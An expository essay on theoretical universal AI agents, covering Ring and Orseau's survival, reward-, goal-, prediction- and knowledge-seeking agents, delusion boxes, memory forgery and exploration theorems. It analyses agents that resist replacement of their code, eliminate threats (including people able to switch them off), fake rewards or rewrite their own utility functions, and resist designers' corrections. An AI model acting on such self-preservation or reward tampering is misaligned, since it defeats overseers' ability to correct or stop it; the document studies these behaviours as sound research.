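The agents in the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper are immortal. The delusion box may deprive them of information, but nothing they do can stop them from running. In the second half, Ring and Orseau make each agent's program part of the world, where the environment can read and overwrite it. They then consider which agents would act to protect their programs.

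### How an agent can die in the model

The agent's code is now part of the inner environment, behind the delusion box. An imaginary, infinitely fast device outside the world runs whatever code is stored there. Each action has three parts: the ordinary action, the program for the box, and a proposal for the code that should run next. Each observation contains the box's output and the code that will actually run next. The environment can accept the agent's proposal or install different code. The box can't alter the part of the observation that contains the code, so the agent can't use it to deceive itself about whether its code is intact.

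Planning changes in one place. An immortal agent's plan assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. A modifiable agent can't assume this, because different code may be choosing by then. Its plan becomes

v(h, a) = Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) · [γ(t, k) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history h followed by the action a and the observation o, k is the length of h′, c is the code contained in o, and c(h′) is the action that this code would take. That action is the agent's own best choice if the code is unchanged, or whatever the new program does if the environment has installed one. The utility function u is the same in both cases, so the agent uses its present goal to score even the future in which another program has replaced it.

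In this sense, an agent dies when its code no longer pursues its utility. Ring and Orseau mostly consider replacement by a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action at every step whatever it observes. Observations keep arriving, but the simpleton does not choose between actions. Death need not be permanent, since the environment can restore the original code.

The external device is a large idealisation, because a real program competes with everything else for computing time and memory. Orseau and Ring (2012) went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* and proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment. The environment can modify these agents and limits the time and space they can use.

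### An agent that only wants to survive

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent for comparison. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise, counted over the same window as the reward seeker's. It has some reason to explore, because understanding its surroundings can help it avoid more dangers, but only as far as it expects exploring to be safe.

According to Statement 5, this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In the example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves its code alone, and action 0 deletes the code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Deletion works like a negative reward, so Ring and Orseau reuse a proof technique that Orseau had applied to AIXI. Once the agent believes strongly enough that it is in this environment, it never tries action 0 again.

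A rough bound shows how strong the belief has to be. Let P be the agent's belief that it is in this world and m the number of steps it counts. In this world, action 0 costs the agent at least one point. In any other world, action 0 could at best save its code for all m steps, which is worth m points. The agent therefore avoids action 0 once P is greater than m(1 − P), or

P > m/(m + 1)

With 99 steps, the agent stops by the time it is 99 per cent sure. It may stop much sooner, because the bound assumes that action 0 is as useful as possible in every other world.

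The agent is at risk because the world may change after its last test. If action 0 later opened a shelter that protected the agent's code, the agent would never find out. So a goal of pure survival doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn what it needs to survive.

Ring and Orseau consider it intuitively clear that a survival agent will not use the delusion box, since forged observations give it no information about threats to its code. An exception would be an environment that modifies agents unless they use the box.

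### When a reward seeker behaves like a survival agent

A reward seeker with a delusion box can give itself the highest reward at every step for as long as it keeps running. Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. It needs the following conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run, the original agent and a simpleton that always sets the box to output zero.
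- The observation has room for the true reward alongside the forged one, so the agent can fake its reward and still watch for danger.
- Both agents already know the true environment.

While its code is intact, the reward seeker programs the box to give it a reward of 1. Once the simpleton takes over, the box outputs 0 and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in charge, so the reward seeker's utility is the same as the survival agent's, apart from a lag of one step. The reward depends on the code that chose the latest action, while the survival agent's utility depends on the code that will choose the next one. This difference matters only at the edge of the horizon. For agents that still have to learn about their environment, the result is again only an expectation.

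The reward seeker's resistance to replacement depends mainly on the first condition. Suppose the simpleton instead sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. The reward seeker's utility is then 1 at every step whether or not its code survives, so it has no reason to resist replacement. The survival agent still resists. A reward seeker has reason to protect its code only because, in Ring and Orseau's example, no other program will continue to obtain the rewards.

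In an earlier thought experiment, the simpleton gambit, the environment offers an agent a reward for turning itself into a simpleton. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, asked whether agents that can rewrite their own code would modify themselves "toward their own detriment". The environment can read the agents' code but not change it, so it can check that an agent has really become a simpleton before rewarding it.

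The Alignment Forum's page *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer that gives an agent a higher reward than it could get in any other way, but afterwards leaves it able to take only some default action. A utility maximiser would accept, but if it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with a very low payoff and no way to recover.

Suppose a reward seeker expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work and is offered 1 per step if it takes the gambit. If the offer is false, it will get nothing. It should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 50 per cent likely to be genuine. If it had a reliable delusion box, it could already get 1 per step, so even a slight doubt about the offer would be a reason to refuse. The survival agent refuses however large the reward, because it doesn't value reward.

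### The goal seeker and the prediction seeker

Ring and Orseau make weaker claims about the other two agents that use the box, and make no numbered statement about either one's survival.

The goal seeker must replace its observations to forge success, but it may need real observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first find a safe state and then use the box for as long as it needs, or it may pursue the goal honestly in the inner environment. If honest work is dangerous, the box becomes more attractive. They suggest the agent could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment.

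The goal seeker's drive to survive lasts only until it reaches its goal, by honest means or otherwise. It can reach the goal only once, so it then has no more utility to gain and, unlike a survival agent, becomes indifferent to replacement.

For the prediction seeker, Ring and Orseau choose a different simpleton, which passes raw observations through the box unchanged. While the original code runs, the agent can feed itself a trivial sequence and predict it perfectly. Once the simpleton's code replaces it, the agent faces the full complexity of the world and makes many errors for a long time. The agent therefore has a strong reason to keep its original code.

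But an agent that sees only the trivial sequence can't see danger approaching. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma", because the agent has to gather information to live longer, and gathering information means making prediction errors. Suppose the agent counts its correct predictions over the next 100 steps, and something may replace its code halfway through, after which it would get every prediction wrong. It could prevent the attack by watching its surroundings for five steps, but it would make five errors while doing so. An attack would cause 50 errors, so watching is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above one in ten. An agent that doesn't watch also gets no new evidence about that chance.

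The prediction seeker's interest in survival, like the reward seeker's, depends on which simpleton would replace it. If the simpleton set the box to output endless zeros, the observations would be perfectly predictable, and the agent would lose nothing by being replaced. Ring and Orseau conclude that all three agents "become mere survival agents". Their arguments support this only for particular kinds of replacement, and for the goal seeker only until it reaches its goal.

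### Why the knowledge seeker is different

A knowledge seeker can't get utility from the box, at least when it can predict the box's output, so it has no endless supply of utility to protect. It still has a reason to protect its code, because it needs to keep choosing informative actions. But according to Statement 7, it "cannot be reduced to a survival agent".

Ring and Orseau argue for this with a related agent that seeks surprise. It scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction and 0 otherwise. They assume that a replaced agent receives nothing but a predictable zero. Only an intact agent can then be surprised, but an intact agent may also go for long periods without a surprise. Its utility therefore doesn't match the survival agent's, which is 1 at every step where the code is intact. (The paper labels the two directions of this implication the wrong way round, but its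 explanation is clear.)

The argument is incomplete for the knowledge seeker itself. A surprise seeker collects points one at a time, whereas the utility of the paper's knowledge seeker depends on the mixture probability of its whole history at a single future date. The argument also assumes that the agents share a horizon function, but the knowledge seeker and the survival agent have different ones. Finally, showing that two utility functions differ doesn't prove that the agents behave differently, since doubling every utility, for example, changes the function but none of the choices.

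Suppose the agent in the corridor with three lamps has seen two of them. It knows that this is its only chance to look at the third, and that if it looks, the environment will permanently replace its code with a simpleton's. There is nothing else to learn. Looking raises a knowledge seeker's utility from −1/4 to −1/8, and the simpleton can't undo this because the observation is already in the history. So the knowledge seeker looks, while the survival agent doesn't, because it would lose every later point. Statement 7 is therefore true for the knowledge seeker too, and the same example works for the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents.

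The other half of the claim, that an agent must be intact to learn, depends on the assumption that a replaced agent receives only predictable observations. Suppose a robot on a train has a camera that points out of the window. If a simpleton replaces the robot's code, the camera still records the same unfamiliar landscape. The mixture probability of the history falls as it would have under the original code, so the history still becomes more informative by the present agent's measure. The agent loses nothing if its original program could have done no better than record the view.

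What survival is worth to a knowledge seeker is therefore a difference:

value of staying intact = expected utility if its own code chooses − expected utility if the replacement chooses

Both terms refer to the agent's horizon. The difference is large when much is left to learn and the agent has to choose its actions well to learn it. It is zero when nothing is left to learn, or when the information will arrive whatever the agent does.

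In their introduction, Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous". They don't measure the effect, but the reason follows from the definitions. A dangerous experiment may be very informative, but if it destroys the agent's code, the agent loses what it would have learned from later experiments. A mortal agent takes that loss into account, so it may decline an experiment that an immortal one would try. It also has a reason to do its safe experiments first, since it has less to lose once it has finished them.

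The size of the loss also matters. In the two-action world of Statement 5, each deletion lasts one step, so a knowledge seeker loses at most one step of deliberate learning. Finding out what action 0 does can be worth that loss. The survival agent loses at most one step's worth of points, and it values that knowledge only if it helps to protect its code.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it tries to survive but doesn't deceive itself. They judge an agent by whether it behaves as its designers intended when they wrote its utility function. They don't consider whether people would benefit from what the agent learned, or whether people could stop it. A knowledge seeker could also protect itself in the ways they list for the goal seeker, which include eliminating threats. Anyone able to switch it off or rewrite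 it is a potential threat to its code.

### Which agents keep their goals

An agent that can rewrite itself could change what it wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would avoid this, because an agent's current goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and proved that it holds only for agents that plan in a particular way.

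They compared three planning rules, which differ in the utility function the agent uses to score the future and the policy it expects to follow later. The last column applies each rule to a knowledge seeker.

| Planning rule | Future scored by | Later actions chosen by | Result for a knowledge seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function the agent will have then | Either the present or the future policy | Changes its goal to one that is always satisfied |
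| Ignorant | The present utility function | The present policy | Is indifferent to changes in its own code |
| Realistic | The present utility function | The policy the agent will have then | Accepts only changes that don't reduce its expected learning |

The hedonistic rule leads to trouble because it lets the agent choose the utility function that will score its later steps. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. The hedonistic rule rates this as the best possible move, since every later step will then score 1, whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its false success. It would then be a survival agent, though it would have become one by changing its goal rather than by forging its inputs.

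A knowledge seeker that plans hedonistically has no protection against this, because its resistance to the delusion box comes from its utility function, which it can replace here.

The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that changing its code will affect its later actions, so it is indifferent between changing its code and leaving it alone, and it might damage its own circuits by accident. A knowledge seeker of this kind would have no drive to survive, however much it had left to learn, because it would plan as if it would keep choosing actions as before.

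Ring and Orseau's modifiable agents follow the realistic rule, since the plan above uses the present utility function to evaluate the actions of whatever code will be running. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. This is guaranteed only for the histories the agent actually encounters, so a new policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise.

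The theorem protects the agent's goal but not its code. A realistic knowledge seeker could let a different program replace it, provided the new program would learn as much. A survival agent would refuse even a perfect substitute, because its utility depends on keeping exactly its original code.

How the agent breaks ties also matters. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) supports the rule that an agent should modify itself only for a strict improvement, because otherwise it has no reason to make the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop this requirement and let the agent break ties in any way. All futures are tied for a knowledge seeker that has learned everything it can. Hibbard's rule would have it keep its code, but the 2016 theorem would allow it to turn itself into a simpleton.

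The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on which modifications it has made, which excludes the survival agent. Finally, it assumes that only the agent can change itself, so it doesn't cover an environment that overwrites the agent against its wishes. Everitt and colleagues also point out that goal preservation can be unwelcome, because if designers make a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

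Any real program would also have difficulty predicting what a successor will do, whereas Ring and Orseau's external device can work out the behaviour of whatever code it finds. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that use proofs to decide whether to approve changes to themselves. Logic limits how well a system can reason about itself. An agent whose method of reasoning is too powerful may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one whose method is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones.

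### A record that the environment can rewrite

A knowledge seeker's utility depends on its history, so it needs an intact memory of that history as well as intact code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring studied what happens if the environment can alter an agent's memory but not its code. The agents in the first part of the paper treat the record in memory as their true history.

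A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by going through its record and working out what it would have done at each step. If the record contains an action it would not have taken, the record is false. But the environment can avoid detection by keeping the agent's real actions. It might let the record grow by ten steps, cut it back by five, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 1,000 steps, it has altered the record about 100 times and the record is only about 500 steps long, but every action in it is still one the agent would have taken.

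A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, an environment can fool a prediction seeker without limit. If every observation is 0, or every observation is 1, the agent soon predicts the sequence perfectly and its actions become easy to compute. The environment can then prepare full records of both histories, with the right actions in each, and swap them at every step. A similar argument applies to the reward seeker, which in some worlds stops exploring and behaves predictably.

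They argue that the knowledge seeker is harder to fool, and that an environment can alter its record only finitely many times without leaving evidence. To forge a convincing record, the environment has to predict what the agent would have done. If it always could, there might be two worlds that differ only in how they respond to actions the agent never takes, and the agent would never learn which one it was in. This would contradict Orseau's earlier result that the knowledge seeker explores enough to learn its environment in the long run.

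This is an argument, not a theorem. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they haven't ruled out that the environment could turn a true record into a false one that still fits the agent's behaviour, without predicting that behaviour step by step. The claim also covers only forgeries that the agent couldn't detect. An agent that discovers a forgery still doesn't recover the observations it has lost.

Orseau and Ring prove that altered memory can defeat any deterministic agent. Their example is an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent responds the same way each time and gets no reward, while an agent that picks its actions at random sometimes picks a different one and is rewarded. With two actions, the random agent averages a reward of one half per step. The universal agents described so far are all deterministic, so a knowledge seeker in a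 similar trap could repeat one experiment forever.

If the environment can rewrite both code and memory, the agent's main test for forgeries also fails. An unfamiliar action in the record might be forged, or an earlier version of the agent might have taken it. Orseau and Ring raise this problem and leave it open.

Losing the record and losing the code affect the agents differently. If the environment erases a survival agent's memory, the agent's utility stays the same as long as its code is intact, though it may be less able to avoid later dangers. Suppose instead that a knowledge seeker scores itself by its record and has seen all three lamps. If the environment erases that record, the agent's utility drops from −1/8 to −1, even though its code is intact.

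An agent that can alter its own record could also fill it with random-looking digits and delete any trace of this, much as it could cheat with the delusion box if its history left out the programs. It has no reason to do so if it scores its plans by the events that actually happen. But if it scores them by what the record will contain, a knowledge seeker can fake its knowledge much as a reward seeker fakes its reward.

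## Proofs about learning, noise and traps

The theorems about knowledge-seeking agents mostly concern how well they learn, which matters for survival because learning can be dangerous. The theorems respond to a defect in AIXI.

### How a reward seeker stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance over time would come to match that of an agent that knew the true environment. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any prior that stays the same whatever the agent's situation.

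AIXI fails because it can stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1/2. Button B gives nothing until some unknown step, and gives 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward, and spreads the other 1/2 over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1/2 at every step is worth 1/2.

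At step 0, pressing A for ever is worth 0.5. Trying B once, and going back to A if it fails, is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent explores. Now suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the agent's belief that B will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt, then or at any later time, is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.9 · 0.5 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455

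The agent therefore presses A forever. If B starts to give reward at step 200, the agent never discovers this and gets half the reward it could.

The agent calculates correctly. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate in time, and this one predicts the payments from A perfectly. But it doesn't learn what would happen if it behaved differently. A knowledge seeker with the same beliefs would keep pressing B, because it would learn nothing from A and has no income to lose.

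### Orseau's theorem for deterministic worlds

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. For a knowledge seeker, value means knowledge rather than reward. Orseau proved in 2011 that his agent has this property for a class of horizon functions, and he made the same claim in the 2014 journal version. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives the result for the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

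As a simplified case, suppose an entropy-seeking agent looks only one step ahead, there are two possible observations, and the true world has a starting weight of 1/1,024. The true world never makes a wrong prediction, so ξ(h), the total starting weight of the worlds that remain, can't fall below 1/1,024. Each observation to which the mixture gave a probability of one half or less cuts ξ(h) at least in half, so there can be at most ten. For a probability of 0.9 or less, the limit is 65. The limit is finite for any threshold below 1, so the agent eventually becomes almost certain of each observation before it arrives.

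The agent always takes the action whose result it finds hardest to predict. Once it is almost certain of that result, it must be at least as certain of the results of all the other actions. It can't be almost certain of something false, because the mixture always gives a probability of at least 1/1,024 to whatever the true world predicts. So the agent learns what every action would do, including those it doesn't take. AIXI's predictions about its own observations improve in the same way, but it chooses actions for their reward, so it can remain ignorant of what the actions it doesn't take would do.

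The horizon needs some restriction, at least for small sets of worlds. The agent in the corridor keeps putting off its look at the three lamps. At every step the best plan is worth three bits, but the agent's actual behaviour gains no information, so the gap between the two never closes. An agent with a fixed final date can't postpone its experiments in this way.

A knowledge-seeking agent can be asymptotically optimal even if it dies, because the definition compares policies from the same history. Once the agent is in a state where it sees the same observation forever, no policy can learn anything more from there, so the agent's policy is as good as any other.

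### A limit on the total information

Orseau and colleagues defined the information-seeking agent for any prior over any countable list of environments, including stochastic ones. The prior determines whether the agent can expect a finite or infinite amount of information over its lifetime.

Suppose the true world μ has a starting weight of w(μ). At each step, the mixture's predictions diverge from the true probabilities by some number of bits. The expected total of these divergences, over an unlimited lifetime, is at most log₂(1/w(μ)). A world with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can therefore teach the agent at most ten bits in this sense. Averaging over all the worlds by their starting weights gives

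total expected information ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂(1/w(ν)) = Ent(w)

The total is finite if the prior has finite entropy. In the example with two buttons, Ent(w) is about 2.5 bits, so a knowledge seeker that pressed B forever would expect to learn at most that much.

The usual universal prior doesn't meet this condition. It gives a world ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. These weights shrink so slowly along the infinite list of worlds that their entropy is infinite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use a slightly steeper prior to make the entropy finite:

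w(ν) ∝ 2^(−K(ν) · (1 + ε))

Here ε is any number above zero. With ε = 0.1, a program of 100 bits gets a weight of 2^(−110) instead of 2^(−100), before scaling. The extra factor of 2^(−εK) shrinks faster than K grows, so the entropy sum converges.

An agent with the usual prior can still plan over a finite horizon, because an observation with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. The total it can learn in any particular world is also finite. But the average of that total over all worlds is infinite, so there is no finite expected amount of information that the agent's exploration must eventually use up.

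### Learning about actions the agent does not take

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, even in stochastic worlds. The mechanism follows from the formula for expected information in the argument about the delusion box, which Aslanides and colleagues also use. In short form:

expected information = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · D(ν, ξ)

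Here D(ν, ξ) is the divergence between world ν's predictions and the mixture's over the course of the plan. No term in the sum is negative, and one of them belongs to the true world μ. For every plan, therefore,

D(μ, ξ) ≤ expected information / w(μ | h)

This holds whether or not the agent carries out the plan. If the agent keeps choosing informative plans and the total information is finite, the expected information from even the best plan should approach zero. The agent's predictions then become accurate for every plan within its horizon, as long as its belief in the true world doesn't also approach zero. Cohen and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that, with probability 1, this belief stays above some positive number.

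For example, suppose the agent expects the most informative remaining plan to yield 0.001 bits of information, and it assigns the true world a probability of 0.1. Its predictions for any plan then diverge from the truth by at most 0.01 bits, so it misjudges the probability of any outcome by at most about six percentage points. The theorem does not bound how long an agent takes to learn this much.

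### Ignoring noise

The same formula applies to noise. If the next observation has the same probabilities in every world that still has weight, as with a coin known to be fair, every divergence in the sum is zero.

An agent may still have a reason to watch noise if the noise has different statistics in different candidate worlds. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60 per cent of the time. The first toss has an entropy of 0.993 bits, of which only 0.007 bits are information about the coin. An information-seeking agent might toss it hundreds of times if no other action offered more information. But all the tosses together can provide at most one bit of information about the coin, because the agent starts with only one bit of uncertainty about which coin it has.

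### Avoiding traps the agent expects

Orseau and colleagues also showed that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more.

The agent avoids traps because it plans ahead. If the mixture gives an action a 10 per cent chance of leading into a trap, the agent's estimate of what it will learn afterwards, up to its horizon, falls by a tenth. When two actions are otherwise equally informative, it takes the safer one. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't count later information, so it lacks this reason to be cautious.

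All the probabilities in this calculation come from the mixture, so the agent avoids only traps it considers likely enough to matter. Suppose pulling a lever is certain to bring the agent one bit of information, and the agent has another 1,000 bits to learn within its horizon. If a world in which the lever is a trap needs a program 40 bits longer than a world in which it is harmless, the trap world starts with about a trillionth of the harmless world's weight. With no evidence either way, the agent expects to lose about a billionth of a bit by pulling the lever, so it pulls. If the lever is a trap, the agent loses all 1,000 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent acted optimally given its beliefs.

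An agent can learn about some dangers from experience. If it has watched many objects break when they fall, it will give more weight to worlds in which it would break too if it fell. But some computable worlds contain traps that leave no evidence until something sets them off, and an agent can't learn about those by being careful.

### Adding curiosity to a reward seeker

AIXI explores too little. One remedy is to give a reward seeker some of a knowledge seeker's curiosity. Tor Lattimore, who co-designed the information-seeking agent, designed an agent called BayesExp to do this. At each step, BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If the amount is above a threshold, it acts as an information seeker for that whole period. Otherwise, it takes one step to pursue reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

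BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. This means its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero, though it may still have bad periods. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* explains that the result requires an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but power discounting doesn't.

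In a 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, it follows a given expedition of m steps with a probability proportional to the information the expedition offers, up to 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a three-step expedition, the maximum is 1/36, and Inq has to make the same random choice three separate times to complete it. If Inq's prior has finite entropy, the available information runs out, so Inq explores less and less and pursues reward with increasingly accurate beliefs.

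Inq has to randomise because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in every computable environment. Orseau's deterministic knowledge seeker is consistent with this result because its optimality concerns knowledge rather than reward.

Inq also explores more recklessly than a farsighted knowledge seeker would. It values an m-step expedition only by the information gained during those m steps, so a fatal last step does not lower the expedition's value. For one-step expeditions, this means Inq ignores danger entirely. Its probability of exploring also does not depend on how much reward it might lose.

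### Why guaranteed explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that this recklessness extends beyond Inq. Their main theorem covers any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in every computable environment, provided the No Heaven Assumption holds. This assumption says that in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum. The agent may still receive the highest reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

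Under this assumption, any event that one can define in terms of the agent's history will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least a certain probability ε. For the event "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

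The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose an agent has many opportunities to walk along a cliff edge but does so only three times. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the agent walks along the edge a fourth time, after which every reward is the maximum for ever. The second world is computable, and the agent's history fits it as well as the true one. In that world, the agent keeps passing up the chance of maximum rewards for ever, while the rewards it gets stay below the maximum. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

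The agent never stops taking walks along the edge. If each walk has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N walks is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 walks is at most about one in 23,000.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test such possibilities, even when they seem very unlikely.

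In a slightly weaker version of the theorem, which applies to weakly asymptotically optimal agents such as BayesExp, an event either happens or stops being accessible with any regularity. Cohen and colleagues say their conclusions hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven Assumption. BayesExp and Inq decide when to explore by how much they expect to learn, so high rewards don't stop them from exploring.

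The term "incapacitated" makes the theorem seem a little bleaker than it is. Cohen and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people normally have the means to destroy themselves, and that mental hospitals have to take away even pens to prevent this. But an agent that has moved into a shelter where nothing it does can harm it also fits the definition. So the theorem proves that the agent can't go on forever with a recurring opportunity to destroy itself that it never takes, but not that every such explorer dies.

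### Whether to demand so much exploration

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues say seems reasonable given their result. One could therefore object that Bayes-optimality is the better standard, since a Bayes-optimal agent does as well as possible according to its own beliefs and doesn't have to try everything.

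In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader questioned why the paper recommended more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of simply recommending Bayes-optimality. The reply was that the simplest form of parenting already involves a Bayes-optimal agent, which the parent would help. Someone also asked what weaker guarantee might be useful without falling back on maximising expected utility, and the answer was that there probably isn't a good one. Another comment was that expected utility returns as soon as one requires a strategy to do well over a range of plausible environments rather than only in the true one.

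So the reply largely accepts the objection. But Bayes-optimality has its own drawback, since it depends on the prior. Suppose a prior gives great weight to worlds in which any departure from a certain routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior is still Bayes-optimal, but it will keep to the routine as long as the reward is tolerably good, and will never collect the evidence that this belief is false.

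Universal Bayesian agents have other guarantees, but these don't help with traps or change what the 2013 theorems imply for a knowledge seeker. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a newer framework for multi-agent learning, cites two that go back to Hutter's work in 2002. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy some environment rewards it and punishes all departures from it. The other guarantee, self-optimisation, applies only where a single policy can eventually match the average reward of an agent that knew its environment from the start. Traps make this impossible in the class of all computable environments, since an action that is safe in one environment may be fatal in another.

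Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, who may be human. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be trusted not to cause a disaster while exploring.

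### Does the theorem apply to a pure knowledge seeker?

The theorem on destroyed explorers doesn't apply directly to a pure knowledge seeker, because the proof requires an agent that must not miss a future of perfect rewards, and a knowledge seeker doesn't value rewards. Replacing the rewards with information doesn't fix the proof, since an agent whose prior has finite entropy can't expect any fixed amount of information at every step forever.

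The theorem about untaken actions has a similar consequence, though. Suppose a lever is always within reach, the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that pulling it is fatal, and only pulling it will settle the question. The expected information from pulling it stays at 0.081 bits for as long as the agent puts it off. The learning argument requires the expected information from the agent's best plan to approach zero, so the agent must eventually pull the lever or lose access to it.

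Whether it does so depends on its horizon. Suppose the agent discounts information geometrically, by a factor of 0.99 per step, and also has a series of safe experiments to do. Putting off the lever by one step loses 1 per cent of 0.081 bits, or about 0.0008 bits. Pulling it first delays the next safe experiment and puts it at risk, which together lose about 2 per cent of that experiment's information. The agent therefore does the safe experiments until the next one would yield less than about 0.04 bits, and then pulls the lever. With a finite-entropy prior, it will eventually reach that point.

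Now suppose the agent cares only about how much it will know at a date that is always ten steps away. Its best plan is to do safe experiments first and pull the lever just before the date, when it has no other knowledge left to lose. But the date moves back with every step, so the agent keeps postponing the lever as long as there is still a safe experiment worth doing. This delay keeps it alive, whereas the other agent, which also wants to know what the lever does, eventually takes the risk.

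Both calculations assume that the agent receives an observation when it dies, such as a blank that never changes, and learns from it that the lever was fatal. If death brings no observation, the agent gets an answer only if the lever is harmless, and the value of the test has to be calculated differently.

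## Proofs about death, and how its representation changes the result

Theorists of universal agents represent death in two main ways. Either the observations stop, or the agent receives the same observation forever. For a reward seeker with the usual rewards, the two are equivalent. For a knowledge seeker, the choice of representation can determine whether the agent avoids death or seeks it.

### Probability that goes missing

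In the examples so far, the mixture's probabilities for the next observation added up to one. In Hutter's framework the mixture is a semimeasure, which means these probabilities can add up to less than one. This happens because some candidate programs run forever without producing another observation, so their weight doesn't count towards any observation. Nobody can remove all such programs in advance, since no algorithm can tell which programs will always produce a next output.

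For example, suppose an agent has three candidate worlds with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it opens a hatch, the first world shows darkness, the second shows light, and the third produces nothing. The mixture gives darkness a probability of 0.5 and light a probability of 0.3. The shortfall is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

One could remove the shortfall by Solomonoff normalisation, which here means dividing both probabilities by 0.8 to get 0.625 and 0.375. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead keep the shortfall and interpret it as the agent's belief that it has a 20 per cent chance of dying if it opens the hatch.

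Their reason is that an agent's policy chooses each action from a history that ends in an observation. If no observation arrives, the policy has nothing to respond to, so the agent never acts again. This is a more complete death than having its code replaced, after which observations keep arriving. The definition is also very general, because for any sequence of death risks there is a semimeasure whose shortfalls equal those risks.

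### The equivalence with a death-state

A death-state is a state the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same observation forever. Martin and colleagues show how to add a death-state to any environment whose probabilities sum to less than one. They introduce an observation that the original environment never produces, with a reward of zero, and give it all the missing probability so that the total is one. Once the agent has received this observation, it receives it at every later step.

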